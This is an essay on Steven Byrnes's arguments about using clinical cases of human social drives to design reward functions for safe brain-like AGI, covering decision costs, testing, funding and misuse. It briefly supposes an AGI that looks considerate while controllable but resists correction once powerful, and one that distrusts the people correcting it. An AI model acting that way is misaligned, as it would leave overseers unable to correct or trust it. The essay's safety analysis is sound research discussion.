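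Byrnes thinks people have many social drives, with separate circuits for play, loneliness, love, lust and the desire to be feared, but he sees basically no use for these in making an AGI safe. He isn't entirely consistent, because his list of drives he has no use for includes the drive to think about and interact with other people, yet later in the same document he says programmers should probably make paying attention to people rewarding. Williams syndrome may involve an unusually strong form of that drive, so the syndrome could matter more to an engineer than the list implies.

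Researchers who start from the desired motive still don't know how to give an AGI a motive like helpfulness. Programmers could reward it for labelled examples of helping, but it is unclear what counts as helping in unusual cases, such as talking a man out of his belief in a false god. In *Conclusion*, the last post of his introductory series (revised in 2026), Byrnes says he has no great ideas for making an AGI refine such concepts in ways people would endorse. Nature also has no example of a controlled AGI, though it does have people who are sometimes kind. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work on both approaches for now.

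### What the disagreement is about

People who agree about every patient could still disagree about how much weight to give the cases, partly because they disagree about how many circuits produce most human social behaviour. Byrnes hopes that engineers might be able to explain 80 per cent of that behaviour by understanding only 20 per cent of the circuitry.

Suppose that people have 50 social circuits. If three of them account for most social behaviour, losing one of those three should produce a patient with striking symptoms. If each contributes 2 per cent, losing one would be too small a change for a doctor to notice. Striking cases therefore seem to favour Byrnes's hope that a few circuits matter most, although a low gain shared by all 50 would also produce a very callous person.

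Even if Byrnes's hope is right, the remaining 20 per cent of behaviour could be what keeps people safe. An AGI with a partial copy of human social drives might be pleasant on most days and still lack whatever stops people from forcing happiness on others.

The weight of clinical cases also depends on how human-like the AGI will be. If it were like a human in every respect, engineers could predict its behaviour by looking at people, but Byrnes is sure that it won't be. It might have ten times as many virtual neurons as a brain could hold, and he doesn't know whether the extra intelligence would change its motives. He sees no obvious connection between intelligence and motives in people, citing the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was brilliant and apparently kind, and the physicist William Shockley, who was brilliant and, in his opinion, awful. To argue that such an AGI was safe, engineers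 would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce morality, which Byrnes compares to a textbook that nobody has written. Clinical cases could help researchers develop and test that theory, but couldn't replace it.

In January 2026 Byrnes guessed that superintelligent brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, though he added that it could be sooner or later. If it takes 25 years, researchers may have time to find the circuits first. But in the scenario his *Notes* address, one group has already built a brain-like AGI and others will follow within a year or two, or possibly months, so that group can't wait for researchers to map the hypothalamus.

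### Adding too much or leaving something out

An engineer can err by adding a suggested component that isn't a real unit in the brain or by leaving out one that matters.

The first mistake may be harmless, because a reward doesn't need a counterpart in the brain to make an AGI behave well. An added component does harm when it produces bad behaviour or makes people think they have solved a problem they haven't. For example, an engineer who misread SM's case and added a strong wariness of strangers might get an AGI that distrusted the people trying to correct it.

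Leaving out a component that matters can be harder to notice, because a callous AGI could look considerate as long as people could stop it. While the AGI is still weak, engineers could see the problem and add the missing reward, but trial-and-error debugging becomes unsafe once the AGI is powerful enough to resist.

Which mistake is worse therefore depends on the drive. If an engineer has to decide without further tests, she should add a component when the chance that it matters is greater than

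cost of adding it wrongly ÷ (cost of adding it wrongly + cost of leaving it out wrongly)

Suppose that wrongly leaving out sympathy would do 100 units of harm and wrongly adding it would do 20. A designer should then add it if the chance that it matters is above 17 per cent. If the harms were reversed for wariness of strangers, she should add it only if that chance was above 83 per cent. The same quality of clinical evidence could therefore justify adding sympathy and leaving out wariness.

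Designers could add a component as a precaution without meeting the much stricter standard proposed earlier for relying on it. If they had no time to find anything better, it could be sensible to include a sympathy reward with a 30 per cent chance of mattering, but not to tell people that the AGI was safe because it had one.

### Cheap tests and short deadlines

Tests change how much a clinical case should affect the decision. Using the same invented costs for sympathy, suppose the chance that sympathy matters is 10 per cent without the clinical evidence and 30 per cent with it. A test in artificial agents gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the engineer always acts on the result. A cheap test costs 2 units and an expensive one costs 15. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

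| Choice | Without the clinical evidence | With the clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave sympathy out | 10 | 30 |
| Add it untested | 18 | 14 |
| Run the cheap test first | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Run the expensive test first | 17.8 | 19.4 |

If an engineer can test a reward component with little effort, she should do so regardless of the clinical evidence, and the result will decide the design. Clinical evidence is mainly useful for choosing which components to test first when she has many candidates.

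If a deadline rules out testing, or the only test is expensive, the clinical evidence changes what she should do, from leaving sympathy out to adding it. Clinical cases therefore seem to influence a design most when nobody has time to check them, which is an uncomfortable result.

The cheap test is useful only if it predicts what a powerful AGI would do. If its result were no more accurate than a coin toss, running it would lead to a loss of 24 units in the right-hand column, compared with 14 for adding sympathy untested. Byrnes thinks that even sandbox tests (trials in a closed computer environment) and inspection of the AGI's internal workings together would probably not be enough.

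A team on a short deadline may still be able to test reward functions. Byrnes assumes that training a brain-like AGI will need little computing power, so the team could try many of them quickly. It couldn't speed up a study of babies with Williams syndrome in the same way. Evidence about people therefore has to be ready before the team starts, which is a good reason to collect it now, even for someone who would give it little weight in a design today.

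### Uses that need little proof

Some uses of clinical cases are worthwhile even if nobody knows what caused the condition. The easiest is listing ways an AGI could go wrong. Byrnes sees this as a general advantage of following human templates, because engineers can draw on what they know about people. For example, psychopathy suggests that charm is poor evidence of concern for others, whether the charming person lacks a drive or has one with low gain. But clinical cases won't suggest every danger. Byrnes also worries about an AGI that cares so much about teddy bears that it spends resources on them that could have helped people, and clinicians have probably never seen a patient like that.

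Test scenarios require only slightly more evidence, since a bad one wastes little time. If sociopaths try to make people pity them, testers can catch an agent breaking a rule and see whether it does the same. If people with Williams syndrome trust strangers too readily, testers can have a friendly stranger ask the agent for somebody's private information. Because experiments on generosity after amygdala damage conflict, testers can measure the agent's generosity both with and without a risk of betrayal.

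Choosing which experiments to fund requires better evidence because money is scarce. *Conclusion* cites an estimate of about $150 million a year for AGI safety worldwide and gives a guess that well under 1 per cent of it goes to technical AGI safety work that isn't about language models. That would be less than $1.5 million, which a few large brain-imaging studies could use up.

Byrnes rates research programmes out of five stars. He gives five to working out how human social instincts operate and four to designing reward functions, or five if the work is aimed at making AGI safe. His impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards and almost none that directly address what its reward function is. He gives three stars to checking whether his own account of the brain is correct, partly because he is already confident in it, though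 he calls that confidence unjustifiable. Someone less confident should rate that work higher, since he also says the rest of the series should be thrown out if his neuroscience is wrong. Whichever rating is used, a clinical study deserves funding mainly if it could distinguish between explanations, for example by measuring the wish for approval along with sympathy.

Deciding the terms of a reward function requires by far the most evidence. A diagnosis provides none of the details that an engineer has to specify. She can't avoid this problem by including only the terms she is sure of, because leaving a term out is also a decision about the reward function.

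### Misusing knowledge of social drives

Anyone who learned how to make an AGI kind would probably also learn how to make it cruel. If a programmer can fix the friend-or-enemy sign at "friend", another can set it to "enemy" for people of a particular nationality. If programmers can choose whose approval an AGI wants, a dictator can have it want his. The motive could also be commercial. Byrnes expects competition to favour replacing generous AGIs with selfish, ruthlessly competitive ones.

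The same knowledge could be used on people. Byrnes expects many people to care about the welfare of AGIs that have charisma and cute animated faces, whether or not the AGIs feel anything. A company that knew which looks and tones of voice trigger the human desire for approval could build a product that people would find very hard to stop talking to.

Byrnes is more worried about research into how the brain learns, because it could help someone build a brain-like AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe. He gives that research minus five stars. Understanding social drives should be much less risky in this respect. Scientists can study how a rat learns using just cheese and electric shocks, without knowing what else it finds rewarding, and a callous AGI could be as capable as a kind one. But the two kinds of research are hard to separate, because the complete wiring diagram of the brain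 that Byrnes wants for finding the social circuits would presumably also help people work out the learning algorithm.

Keeping discoveries about social drives secret also has a drawback, since whoever builds the first brain-like AGI may not know the researchers who made them. Byrnes says that most groups working towards such systems are committed to publishing their ideas and code promptly, and he has published his own theory of social drives. Without work like his, those groups might give their AGIs no social drives. But they might also read about sympathy, add that drive without the drive for approval, and create the AGI that keeps everyone on heroin.

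The danger of publishing depends on how detailed the knowledge is. A list of ways an AGI might be callous would be of little use to someone who wanted to build a callous AGI, since they could simply leave out the social rewards. Tested code for deciding who counts as a friend would be far more useful to them, so researchers should think harder before publishing it.
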